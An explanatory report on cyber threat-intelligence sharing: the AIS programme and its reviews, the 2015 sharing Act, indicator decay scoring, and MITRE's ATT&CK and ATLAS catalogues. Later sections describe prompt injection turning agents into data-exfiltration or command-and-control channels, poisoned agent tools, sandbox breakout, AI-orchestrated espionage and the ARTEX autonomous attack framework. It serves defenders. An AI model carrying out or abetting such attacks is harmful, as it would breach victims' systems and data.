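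The total of 10 million probably also counts many indicators twice, because it is the sum of three collections and the platform added more than 4 million entries to each of the two large ones. If both received the same indicators, AIS distributed fewer than 6 million distinct items in 2024.

The inspector general largely blames CISA for the loss of participants, saying it did too little to recruit and keep members. The change of format may also have contributed, though the inspector general doesn't make this connection and the biggest drop came earlier, in 2021. CISA introduced STIX 2.1 and TAXII 2.1 in March 2022 and switched off the old version in May 2023. Membership fell from 135 to 88 that year. CISA officials also complain that security vendors support the latest specifications inconsistently, which prevents some agencies from loading shared indicators into their own equipment.

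Participant counts cover only direct connections, so they also miss agencies and companies that receive AIS data through shared services, industry groups and commercial products. The Treasury's security operations centre, for instance, opted out of AIS and got the department's indicators through AlienVault, an aggregator. Some of the members who left may have done something similar.

The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, has pointed out that the inspector general's 2024 criticism of AIS rested mainly on falls in the numbers of participants and indicators. Neither number measures whether AIS helped anyone stop an attack, and there is little evidence on that. For the 2025 review, DHS OIG asked 135 participants for their views, but only ten replied, all private organisations. They said AIS was useful, but organisations that find a service useless rarely answer surveys about it.

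IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) combines reviews of six departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and gives a better idea of how much material reached its intended users. The federal collection held over 5.3 million items in 2024. That year, the Department of Energy received 274,972 items through AIS, and the Department of Justice received 123,172, about a third fewer than in 2023. Commerce received some but did not count them. The departments may count differently, and a sensible recipient filters out most of what it gets. Still, the tenfold rise in AIS's volume did not bring a comparable rise in what these departments received.

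Participants' main complaint was about relevance. CISA officials said participants could cope with the volume of indicators but struggled to pick out the ones relevant to their industry. Some network sensors have little storage, so a water utility can't load every indicator and needs to know which 5,000 matter to it. Commerce officials said many AIS indicators lacked the context to show whether they were still relevant. DHS OIG had heard similar complaints about indicators from 2017 and 2018, and again about those from 2019 and 2020. CISA has since started scoring each indicator so that participants can filter out the ones it trusts less.

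Classification explains some of the missing context. CISA can release an indicator, such as an address, that came from a secret source, but it may have to withhold the reasons for suspecting it. Treasury officials complained that such indicators often arrived with no explanation. CISA also tried sharing classified indicators directly with a few companies, but stopped after 2023 because the successes did not justify the cost of technology and staff.

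The two reviews' findings on timeliness differ, but both can be right. DHS OIG examined 34 unclassified items from 2023 and 2024 and judged that CISA had shared them promptly, but the Treasury's operations centre said that information from CISA arrived several weeks or months after the attackers had been active. The joint report treats sharing as timely if it happens in real time or as fast as operations allow, so CISA can meet that standard by forwarding an indicator within seconds, even if the contributor held it for a month. TAXII can speed up transfer between servers, but it can't reduce the time people take to discover an attack, investigate it and decide to tell anyone.

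AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 direct participants. Counting indirect recipients would lower that figure. CISA told the inspector general in 2025 that it had no near-term plan to close the service and would finish weighing its costs and benefits by June 2026.

### The legal status of the 2015 Act

Sharing in the United States also depends on a law with an expiry date, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It has the same initials as the agency CISA, and many documents call it "CISA 2015". The Act makes sharing voluntary and removes some reasons a company's lawyers might advise against it. If the bank follows the Act's procedures, including removing unrelated personal information, it is protected from certain lawsuits. Competing companies can exchange threat information without breaking antitrust law, and what they give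 the government is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, as Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains.

The Act's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, during a dispute over government funding. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, and it lapsed again for a few days. According to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), President Trump signed an extension on 3 February that ran to 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively from the original expiry date. DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that in September Congress extended the Act to 11 December through another stopgap funding bill.

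As of early November 2026, the Act is in force but due to expire within weeks. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035. A Senate vote to begin debating its own version failed in July, and that debate has still not begun. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations have asked negotiators to keep the House provision. The main obstacle to a long renewal has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant Senate committee and wants changes to address free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

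It's unclear how much the lapses have reduced sharing. CISA officials expected less sharing through AIS if the Act expired, but the inspectors' figures stop at the end of 2024. Even without a lapse, the short extensions probably give companies less reason to build automated connections, since their legal protection may disappear before the work is finished.

The Act defines a cybersecurity threat broadly, as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a system or its data. The definition does not require a human attacker, so a record of an AI agent breaking into a server would probably qualify. It is less clear whether the definition covers a control incident that leaves every system secure, such as an unauthorised payment. The House bill would add a definition of artificial intelligence to the Act, but whether AI companies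 share information will depend on more than liability protection.

### The Pyramid of Pain

If most shared data consists of file signatures and web addresses, it matters how easily an attacker can replace them. In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked types of indicator, in what he called the *Pyramid of Pain*, by how much trouble an attacker has when defenders start to detect them. The table lists the types from the bottom of the pyramid to the top, with examples from the bank's case.

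| Type of indicator | Example | Bianco's rating for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | the hash of `invoice.exe` | trivial |
| IP address | 203.0.113.40 | easy |
| Domain name | a domain that InvoiceRAT contacts | simple |
| Network or host artefact | an odd file path that InvoiceRAT always creates | annoying |
| Tool | InvoiceRAT itself | challenging |
| TTPs | the false invoice with its spreadsheet | tough |

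Hashes are at the bottom because changing one byte of a file gives it a completely different hash. A hash is the most precise indicator in the table and never becomes wrong, but an old one almost never matches anything because the attacker will have stopped using the file. An old internet address may well match, but by then it could belong to someone unrelated to the attack.

Replacing a tool takes more work, because the attacker has to find or write another one, test it and learn its quirks. Replacing a method takes the most work. An attacker who can no longer use false invoices, for example, has to find a new way in.

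Bianco's ranking is a practitioner's rule of thumb, not a measurement, and it has exceptions. An attacker who has built an operation around one hijacked server may find that address hard to give up. The pyramid also leaves out how hard indicators are for defenders to use, which tends to increase towards the top as well. To catch a false invoice, the hospital needs software that inspects attachments, or staff who notice that something is wrong. That difficulty helps explain why feeds contain so much material from the lower levels, even though the pyramid is well known in the field.

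AI agents might also reduce some of the attacker's work. If an agent can write and test a replacement for InvoiceRAT in an afternoon, detection at the tool level becomes much less painful for the attacker than it was in 2013. An agent might not change its methods as readily, because it may keep repeating patterns that come from its model or harness.

### How an indicator loses value over time

The pyramid implies that different indicators should lose value at different rates. With a STIX expiry date, an indicator is as good as new one day and worthless the next. MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat information, can instead reduce an indicator's score gradually. Iklody, Wagener and colleagues described the method in *Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (2018):

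```
score(t) = base_score × (1 − (t / τ)^(1/δ))
```

Here *t* is the time since someone last reported seeing the indicator, or since its creation if nobody has. The lifetime τ (tau) is how long the score takes to reach zero, where it stays. The decay speed δ (delta) sets the shape of the decline. If δ is 1, the score falls in a straight line. Above 1 it falls steeply at first, and below 1 it stays high for a long time and then drops. The base score, from 0 to 100, combines the receiver's trust in the source with the labels analysts have put on the indicator.

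Take the address 203.0.113.40 with a base score of 80, a lifetime of 30 days and a decay speed of 2. These are illustrative settings for something an attacker can replace easily. After a week the score is

```
80 × (1 − (7/30)^(1/2)) = 80 × (1 − 0.483) = 41.4
```

Compare a detection rule for the way the false invoice's spreadsheet launches its download. The attacker is likely to keep this habit, so the rule gets a lifetime of 730 days and a decay speed of 0.5, which makes the exponent 2. After a year its score is

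```
80 × (1 − (365/730)^2) = 80 × (1 − 0.25) = 60.0
```

| Days since last seen | Address | Spreadsheet rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 1 | 65.4 | 80.0 |
| 7 | 41.4 | 80.0 |
| 14 | 25.3 | 80.0 |
| 30 | 0 | 79.9 |
| 365 | 0 | 60.0 |

If the hospital acted only on indicators that score at least 30, it would stop blocking the address after about 12 days but keep the spreadsheet rule for about 577 days. A bank that loses customers whenever it blocks a harmless address might set the threshold at 60, while a power station that exchanges little traffic with outside networks could set it at 10.

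A new sighting sets *t* back to zero. If the hospital reports a connection to the address on day 10, the score returns to 80 and the block lasts until about day 22. Indicators still in use therefore stay active, and the rest expire without anyone revoking them.

The results depend on the settings, however. Someone has to choose the lifetime, preferably from data on how long attackers keep that kind of address. If an agent moved between rented servers every few hours, its addresses would need a lifetime in hours. Sightings can also make the score wrong. If a hosting company gives 203.0.113.40 to a popular shop, hospital staff will visit the shop every day. Software that reports each visit as a sighting will keep restarting the lifetime, so the now harmless address will hold a high score for as long as the visits continue.

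## How MITRE's catalogues describe adversary behaviour

The bank's spreadsheet rule stays useful for years because attackers change their habits slowly. But habits are harder to share than addresses such as 203.0.113.40, which everyone writes in much the same way. For the same behaviour, one analyst may write "malicious nightly job" and another "persistence through the task scheduler". MITRE supplies common names for such behaviour in two free catalogues. ATT&CK covers what adversaries do to ordinary computer systems, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems.

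### One technique, from goal to log entry

Suppose the bank investigates why the infected workstation sent out data every night. It finds that InvoiceRAT had added itself to Windows Task Scheduler, a built-in tool that runs programs at set times. The ATT&CK entry for this behaviour, Scheduled Task, links to the other parts of the catalogue.

ATT&CK lists each technique (a general method) under one or more tactics (the attacker's goals). Scheduled Task/Job (T1053) comes under Persistence (keeping a foothold), Execution (running malicious code) and Privilege Escalation (gaining higher permissions), because a scheduled program can run again after a restart and may run with an administrator's rights. *Sub-techniques* are narrower. T1053.005 covers Windows Task Scheduler, and T1053.003 covers cron, the Linux equivalent.

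The entry also lists procedures from real attacks. For example, APT41, a Chinese hacking group, kept its DEADEYE malware running with scheduled tasks whose names resembled those of Windows' own. ATT&CK lists APT41 under *groups* and DEADEYE under *software*, which includes malware and legitimate tools that attackers misuse. The tasks were part of a *campaign*, which MITRE's *Campaigns* page defines as intrusion activity over a specific period with common targets and objectives. In this campaign, which MITRE calls C0017 because it had no public name, APT41 got into at least six US state government networks between May 2021 and February 2022.

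The remaining parts are for defenders. *Mitigations* make a technique harder to use, for example by limiting which accounts can schedule tasks. A *detection strategy* describes a general approach to catching the technique, and each *analytic* under it gives the logic for a particular platform, such as Windows. MITRE introduced detection strategies and analytics in version 18 of ATT&CK, in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) calls the defensive material the release's most significant change.

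Analytics depend on *data components*, the kinds of record that a defender can collect. This technique uses the component Scheduled Job Creation. A changelog from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre with private-sector members, lists the component's sources, including Windows event 4698 (logged when someone creates a task) and the cron log on Linux. The changelog also advises defenders to look for jobs created by unusual users and tasks that run scripts from unusual folders.

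The bank could therefore raise an alert when an accounts clerk's account creates a scheduled task that runs a program from the downloads folder. The alert would still work after the attacker changed InvoiceRAT's address and hash. It would also go off for some harmless software that schedules its own updates, so someone would have to tune it.

The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) gives the size of each part of ATT&CK version 20, released on 13 October 2026. These figures are for Enterprise, the largest of ATT&CK's three divisions. The other two cover mobile devices and industrial control systems.

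| Part of ATT&CK | In the scheduled-task example | Entries in version 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | Persistence | 15 |
| Technique | Scheduled Task/Job (T1053) | 227 |
| Sub-technique | Scheduled Task (T1053.005) | 479 |
| Group | APT41 | 178 |
| Software | DEADEYE | 842 |
| Campaign | C0017 | 57 |
| Mitigation | limit who can schedule tasks | 44 |
| Detection strategy | look for suspicious new tasks | 703 |
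| Analytic | the logic for Windows | 1,770 |
| Data component | Scheduled Job Creation | 106 |

Procedures have no row because ATT&CK doesn't number them. ATT&CK has 703 detection strategies and a combined 706 techniques and sub-techniques, so nearly every technique or sub-technique seems to have a detection strategy.

The catalogue may list a detection strategy that a hospital has not put into practice. Many organisations colour in ATT&CK's *matrix*, a grid with a column of techniques under each tactic, to show which techniques they can detect. A single rule for scheduled tasks is enough to turn that technique's square green, even if the rule misses three of the ways attackers can create tasks.

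### Admission by evidence

MITRE (2026) describes its ATT&CK catalogue as "grounded in real-world observations". Campaign entries draw on public reporting, and MITRE links each technique to the report that describes it. MITRE warns that these lists include only the techniques that public sources reveal, so APT41 may have used techniques in the C0017 campaign that the entry doesn't mention.

The requirement keeps ATT&CK from filling up with attacks that nobody carries out. Defenders have limited time, and a bank that has yet to detect malicious scheduled tasks shouldn't be preparing for something that has only worked in a laboratory. But it means the catalogue will always lag behind events. The catalogue also reflects the interests of the companies that publish reports. An intrusion at a large bank with a security contractor is more likely to end up in ATT&CK than one at a small clinic that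 just wipes its computers.

### Counting across reports

If the bank reports a scheduled task and the hospital reports a cron job, and both label the technique T1053, software can count them together without parsing either description. An analyst could then count how many of last year's intrusions used scheduled jobs, or find which techniques APT41 shares with another group. Anthropic counted 13,873 actions by 832 banned accounts this way, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026).

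Such totals show how often people reported a technique, which may differ a good deal from how often attackers used it. They also depend on analysts assigning the same technique number to the same behaviour. Analysts could classify a scheduled task with a misleading name as T1053, as disguise, or as both.

MITRE distributes ATT&CK as STIX, so software that reads threat feeds can read the catalogue too. Techniques are STIX attack patterns, groups are intrusion sets, and mitigations are courses of action. To add the scheduled task to its earlier bundle, the bank needs only two more objects (again with short identifiers):

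```json
{ "type": "attack-pattern", "id": "attack-pattern--1",
  "name": "Scheduled Task",
  "external_references": [
    { "source_name": "mitre-attack",
      "external_id": "T1053.005" } ] },

{ "type": "relationship", "id": "relationship--4",
  "relationship_type": "uses",
  "source_ref": "malware--1",
  "target_ref": "attack-pattern--1",
  "description": "InvoiceRAT creates a task that runs it at 2 a.m." }
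```

The second object holds the procedure, as it does in MITRE's data. If the bank and the hospital each write an attack-pattern object for scheduled tasks, a receiver can match the two by the ATT&CK ID T1053.005, even though their STIX identifiers differ. The bank and the hospital could also avoid the duplicate by pointing to MITRE's own object.

STIX has no object types for tactics, detection strategies or analytics, so MITRE created its own for ATT&CK and added properties with the prefix `x_mitre_` to the standard types. This is a precedent for other groups that need to describe something STIX leaves out, though most can't expect security vendors to support their new object types as readily as they support MITRE's.

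### The cost of revision

MITRE updates ATT&CK twice a year. Bergeron and Robbins (2025) point out in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* that tools using the catalogue usually stay tied to the version that was current when they were built. Most changes cause few problems, because adding a technique doesn't change the existing technique numbers. Reorganisations are more disruptive. The July edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2020) records one of the largest, which introduced sub-techniques and cut the number of Enterprise techniques from 266 to 156.

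Version 19 of ATT&CK, which the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes, replaced the Defense Evasion tactic with two new ones, Stealth and Defense Impairment. Defense Evasion had covered everything attackers did to avoid detection. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), Stealth now covers attackers who blend in with normal activity while the security tools keep running without detecting them. Defense Impairment covers attackers who interfere with the tools, for example by switching them off or deleting their logs.

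The split makes sense for defenders because the single label obscured that the two behaviours call for different work. If InvoiceRAT gives its scheduled task an innocent name, the hospital needs a rule that detects the task despite its name. If InvoiceRAT turns off the antivirus software, the hospital needs an alarm for when a security product stops reporting.

A bank might have 400 detection rules, 60 of which are labelled "Defense Evasion". Software can't simply replace the old label, because the label alone doesn't show which of the two new ones applies. If a rule also has a technique number, the software can look up the technique's new tactic, but some techniques come under both new tactics. Someone has to read the rules that the lookup can't settle. SCYTHE, a company that makes tools for simulating attacks, advised its readers to search their rules and documentation for the old name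 on the day they read about the change.

MITRE also changed some technique numbers. According to Cymulate, another security-testing company, MITRE restructured Impair Defenses (T1562), and interfering with the Windows firewall is now T1686.003. Anyone counting techniques across reports from before and after April 2026 has to convert between the old and new numbers, or the count will show one technique suddenly dropping and another appearing.

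MITRE kept the Defense Evasion tactic's number, TA0005, for Stealth, so a 2024 report that used TA0005 for deleting logs now appears to describe an attacker who hid. Software that checks for obsolete numbers won't catch the mistake, because TA0005 is still valid.

The July 2026 data file for MITRE's second catalogue, *ATLAS* (2026), still lists Defense Evasion and links it to TA0005, which is now the ATT&CK identifier for Stealth. The link remains reasonable because ATLAS uses the tactic for evading AI-based malware detectors, which is closer to Stealth than to Defense Impairment.

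MITRE provides some help with translation. When it *revokes* an entry, it names the replacement, so software can follow the link. In version 19 it revoked nine techniques for industrial control systems. Default Credentials, for example, became a sub-technique of Insecure Credentials. *Deprecated* entries have no replacement, but deprecation can be temporary. In version 20 MITRE brought back a mobile technique that it had last included in version 11.

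The simplest precaution is to record the ATT&CK version next to the number. MITRE's *C0017 enterprise layer*, a file that lists the campaign's techniques for display on the matrix, has a version field set to 19. The bank's attack-pattern object above has no such field, and omitting it would be a mistake in a record that others may read years later.

### AI in ATT&CK, and the Mexican breach

ATT&CK had some entries on attackers' use of AI before version 20. One sub-technique covers obtaining access to an AI system for use in attacks. According to SCYTHE, version 19 added the entries Query Public AI Services and Generate Content. The same release included *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry on a September 2025 espionage operation in which the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations. MITRE lists Generate Content in that entry because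 the attackers had Claude Code document the services it discovered and the passwords it collected.

MITRE's summary of version 20 mentions further "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques in Enterprise, presumably meaning attacks on AI systems and attacks that AI helps to carry out, respectively. Enterprise has only five more techniques and four more sub-techniques than in April, so the new AI entries probably make up no more than about 1% of the total. If some of them cover attacks on AI systems, the boundary between ATT&CK and ATLAS will become less clear, and an analyst may have to decide which catalogue's ID to use.

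The release also has a campaign entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The entry probably draws on a report by the security company Gambit, *The AI-Assisted Breach of Mexico's Government Infrastructure*, since MITRE's wording closely matches the title. According to Expert Insights' summary of Gambit's findings, *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026), the attacker broke into at least nine public bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, took over hundreds of internal systems and stole 195 million citizen records, or about 150 gigabytes of data.

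Gambit believes one person carried out the campaign with Claude Code and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. According to TechRadar, Gambit's report credits AI with generating and executing about 75% of the activity that involved running commands on the victims' machines. An individual chose the targets and kept the data, so the campaign belongs with human attacks that use an agent for much of the work.

Mexican authorities have denied any confirmed breach, according to the news aggregator ThreatCluster. Victims have reasons to play down a theft this large, so the denial is weak evidence against Gambit's account. Still, it means defenders should treat the details as one company's findings, even though the campaign now has an ATT&CK entry.

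Researchers already use several names for what may be the same attackers' work. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, discusses Gambit's report alongside later activity that it calls CL-CRI-1131 and the security company CloudSEK calls Operation Escaneo. ATT&CK has an "Associated Campaigns" field for such overlaps, so a search for one name can find the others.

The AI espionage campaign appeared in ATT&CK about seven months after the operation, and the Mexican AI campaign about eight months after the attacker's last known activity. A defender who relied on ATT&CK for news of such attacks would have learned of them far too late. ATT&CK works better as a vocabulary. Feeds and alerts can use its numbers to describe an attack soon after it is reported, provided that the behaviour already has a number.

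### How ATLAS differs

ATLAS, which dates from 2020, has the same kind of matrix as ATT&CK. The July 2026 file has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to ATT&CK tactics. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers ways of reaching a model, from sending it ordinary queries to obtaining full knowledge of its internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as building an imitation of a bank's fraud-detection model and testing fake transactions on it until one gets through. The attacker can do all of this on a private computer, where the bank can't see it.

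MITRE's ATLAS data file is in YAML, a plain-text format, but ATLAS is also available as STIX. The threat intelligence toolmaker dogesec describes a STIX version that uses the same custom object types as ATT&CK. If an ATLAS technique has a counterpart in ATT&CK, ATLAS lists the counterpart's number. For example, AML.T0000, searching technical databases to learn about a victim's AI, is linked to T1596 in ATT&CK.

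The biggest difference is in what MITRE will admit. ATLAS includes techniques that no attacker is known to have used, and since September 2025 each one has had a *maturity* level to show how strong the evidence is:

| Maturity | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Researchers have shown that the technique works | searching journals for a victim's AI methods |
| Demonstrated | A test or exercise has shown that it works on a realistic system | searching for published weaknesses in AI models |
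| Realized | An attacker has used it in a real incident | acquiring publicly available models and datasets |

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for ATLAS defines "feasible". The levels measure the evidence for a technique, not its difficulty or danger. Attackers surely read journals, which is easy, but this leaves few traces, so the technique is still at the lowest level. Filtering for "realized" techniques gives defenders something like ATT&CK's standard, while including all three levels gives them earlier warning but more speculation.

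ATLAS also changes faster. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that it has moved to monthly releases. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. A project with 16 member organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks, has helped develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, some of which may be included in those totals. Monthly releases suit a field in which new kinds of attack appear every few weeks, but they also mean that tool-makers have to keep up with twelve releases a year instead of two.

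### Techniques involving agents

Many of the additions concern agents. MITRE developed the first set with Zenity, which sells security products for agents, and released it in autumn 2025. One technique in the set is exfiltration (stealing data) through an agent's tools. If the hospital has a scheduling assistant that can read patient records and send email, an attacker who gets a prompt to the assistant could have it email the records to an outside address. At the firewall, the email would look like an ordinary message from the hospital's own software, so the hospital would need to check which tools the assistant used and what data it passed to them.

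PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent* reproduces a later ATLAS technique in which attackers use the victim's agent for command and control, the channel through which they direct machines they have broken into. Many agents can already run commands and reach the internet, so a prompt injection can be enough, and the attacker may not need to install anything like InvoiceRAT. The technique's maturity level is "demonstrated".

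In February 2026 MITRE investigated attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their accounts. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team matched what happened in each incident to ATLAS techniques, then diagrammed the order of the steps to look for *chokepoints*, techniques that attackers rely on. If three attacks start differently but all need the agent to run a command without asking its owner, a confirmation prompt at that point could stop all three.

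*MITRE ATLAS*, an unofficial reference page, states that the investigation found seven new techniques. It also mentions a case study of OpenClaw control interfaces that were open to the internet, where a stranger could find them and take over the agent. The page lists two agent techniques from that month's ATLAS release. Attackers can publish a poisoned tool for agents to install, or use an agent's tools to break out of the restricted environment it runs in. The page cautions that some of its ATLAS figures come from a security vendor, so the count of seven needs checking against MITRE's report.

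In most ATLAS entries, as in the OpenClaw cases, the AI system is the attacker's target or, once the attacker controls it, the means of doing further harm. The adversary is someone other than the AI system. The same is true of MITRE's tactic descriptions in ATLAS. Under Initial Access, the adversary is trying to get into the AI system, and under Lateral Movement, an agent is a valuable target because it often has more permissions than an ordinary user. In ATT&CK's entry on the 2025 espionage campaign, the AI system is no longer the target, but the adversary is still a human, who "used Claude Code" for one step after another.

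## Whether the catalogues can describe an agent as the attacker

Anthropic thinks treating Claude Code as the attackers' tool misses what made the 2025 espionage campaign dangerous. In June 2026 it argued that ATT&CK has no identifiers for an AI system that runs a whole attack, decides where to go next and acts without human involvement. CISA seemed to take the opposite view in an alert on 30 November. MeriTalk quotes the agency as saying that agentic offensive frameworks make attackers faster and let them reach more targets, but "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" they use.

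If CISA is right, the bank can describe an agent's attack with the technique numbers it already uses, but Anthropic's view implies that this description would leave out the most important fact about the attack.

### Anthropic's 832 accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers excluded other banned accounts that lacked enough detail to map. They summarized each account's activity, extracted the TTPs from the summary, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account.

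Every observation fitted an ATT&CK category, but the method made that likely because the researchers were looking for techniques. They probably would not have recorded an agent's choice of its next target as an observation. The result is therefore good evidence that ATT&CK covers the individual actions, but poor evidence that nothing else needs recording.

Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. For example, 560 of them (67%) had it help write malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network). The largest category was Defense Evasion, which MITRE has since split in two.

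Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up three signals: the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a single zero makes the total zero. Suppose a beginner playing with a coding agent accidentally produces a program that spreads between computers. On a scale of 0 to 1, the threat profile might be 0, the model's contribution 0.9 and the potential impact 0.6. Multiplying them gives 0, but averaging them (with equal weights, only for illustration) gives 0.5, or 50 out of 100, which is enough to get someone's attention. The drawback is that the score measures how worrying a case is, not how likely the attack is to succeed.

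The espionage campaign, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, received the maximum risk score of 100, but the number of techniques it used, 30, was not unusual. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The count also differed little by skill, averaging about 16 for the least skilled users and about 20 for the most skilled, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026). Across all the accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so one explains only about 7% of the variation in the other.

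Anthropic attributes the difference to the harness. The attackers connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source intrusion tools and let it run them, interpret the results and choose the next step. According to El lado del mal's *Anthropic LLM ATT&CK Navigator* (2026), people gave only strategic direction.

The comparison shows that counting techniques is a bad way to judge an attacker, but it is less convincing on why GTG-1002 scored 100. The score includes impact, and this campaign broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, so it would probably have scored highly even if people had typed every command. Testing Anthropic's explanation would require campaigns with similar impact but no agent, which a dataset of Claude users doesn't include.

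An analyst with only a list of techniques could still learn something from which techniques were on it, if not from how many. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement, for example, had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group.

### How ARTEX runs an attack

Anthropic's data end four months before the release of ARTEX, the framework behind many of the recent warnings. A GitHub user called Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 as an open-source tool for *penetration testing*, in which an organisation pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Microsoft analysed it in a report of 25 November. Infosecurity Magazine and @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”* describe the process as follows:

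1. The operator names the targets, and a model divides the job into objectives that the software can check.
2. A planner agent looks through a shared store of everything found so far and issues short instructions, called "intents".
3. Worker agents carry out the intents with a command line and attack tools, and add what they find to the store.
4. The planner chooses the next move from the updated store. The cycle repeats until the agents meet the objective or reach a limit.
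5. A reporter agent writes up the attack, with steps for repeating it.

ARTEX is a harness with no model of its own, and the operator can connect almost any model to it. In a 13 November alert, the FBI said the copies attackers controlled mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, so a study of Claude accounts would miss most of this activity. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Flash models are capable and fairly cheap, and the FBI saw no sign that they refuse requests presented as penetration testing.

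The FBI dates the misuse of ARTEX to August. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that by November, Microsoft had seen at least six groups using it, including two North Korean groups and Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for spying on telephone companies. The developer took the original code down on 8 October, but other people had already copied it, and the security company Infrawatch has counted more than 130 variants. CISA's alert names Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI as similar frameworks.

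The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* reports that an executive at the security company CrowdStrike put hands-on hacking at up to 40 commands an hour and ARTEX at more than 1,500. In a case Microsoft describes, an agent went from searching GitHub for exposed passwords to taking data from a company's cloud key store in five minutes.

People are still involved, however. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts from a campaign by Vapor Panda, a group it links to China, in which an operator told the agents to extract administrators' passwords and find machines without CrowdStrike's software. In mid-November Google expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, which implies it did not think they had arrived yet.

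### How far CISA and Anthropic disagree

One of the campaigns that used ARTEX involved password spraying, which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. Between 10 and 14 October, servers belonging to Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, tried to get into 327 accounts at eight organisations. Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, peaking at 2,900 a minute, according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*. ATT&CK gives password spraying the same number, T1110.003, whether an agent, a script or a person does it.

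Microsoft agrees with CISA that ARTEX introduces no new techniques. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that such frameworks mostly target easy openings like leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Anthropic's observations also support CISA, since all of them fitted ATT&CK.

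CISA's claim is weaker for procedures, the last part of "TTPs". Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports Google's view that intrusions still work in the same basic way, but that the frameworks write single-use attack code and adjust to the results as they go. Single-use code leaves the hospital with fewer recurring patterns to recognise. Microsoft found that ARTEX's rapid retries and sudden jumps between stages do stand out in logs, but those are new procedures too.

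Otherwise the two claims are compatible. CISA was advising organisations on what to fix, which has not changed. Anthropic was writing about how to tell a dangerous attacker from an ordinary one, which depends partly on how the attacker combines techniques. The gap may also have narrowed since June, because Anthropic was already discussing changes with MITRE and version 20 added some AI-enabled techniques.

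Greater speed and scale can still change who is at risk. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems points out that skilled attackers used to be scarce and spent their time on valuable targets. Cheap agents can examine a small clinic's forgotten web pages as closely as a ministry's, so obscurity no longer protects the clinic. Roth adds, in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, that an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to switch off a system takes an hour. A hospital told only that the techniques are familiar might not realise how little time it has to respond.

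### A place for autonomy in the record

MITRE could give autonomous orchestration its own technique number, which would let analysts count it across reports. But orchestration serves every goal an attacker has, so for GTG-1002 the technique would have belonged under all 13 tactics involved. Presumably for this reason, Guru and colleagues ask instead for "cross-cutting categories".

El lado del mal, a Spanish security blog, argues that MITRE should develop ATLAS to describe agents as attackers. That would be awkward, because most ATLAS entries describe attacks on AI systems. A hospital that ARTEX attacks may have no AI systems, and it would have to consult a second catalogue to describe a password attack.

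Another option is to record autonomy as a property of the attacker. STIX already has a scale for a threat actor's sophistication and a list of roles. One of the roles is `agent`, but it means anyone who carries out attacks, whether independently or at someone else's direction. Attackers also change their methods. Vapor Panda has been active since 2021, and CrowdStrike had not seen it use AI-driven intrusion tools before October 2026. Labelling it "autonomous" would be wrong for its first five years and only partly right since then. It would be more accurate to record ARTEX as a tool and link it to the October campaign with a dated `uses` relationship, which standard STIX allows. That identifies the harness but doesn't show how much the harness decided.

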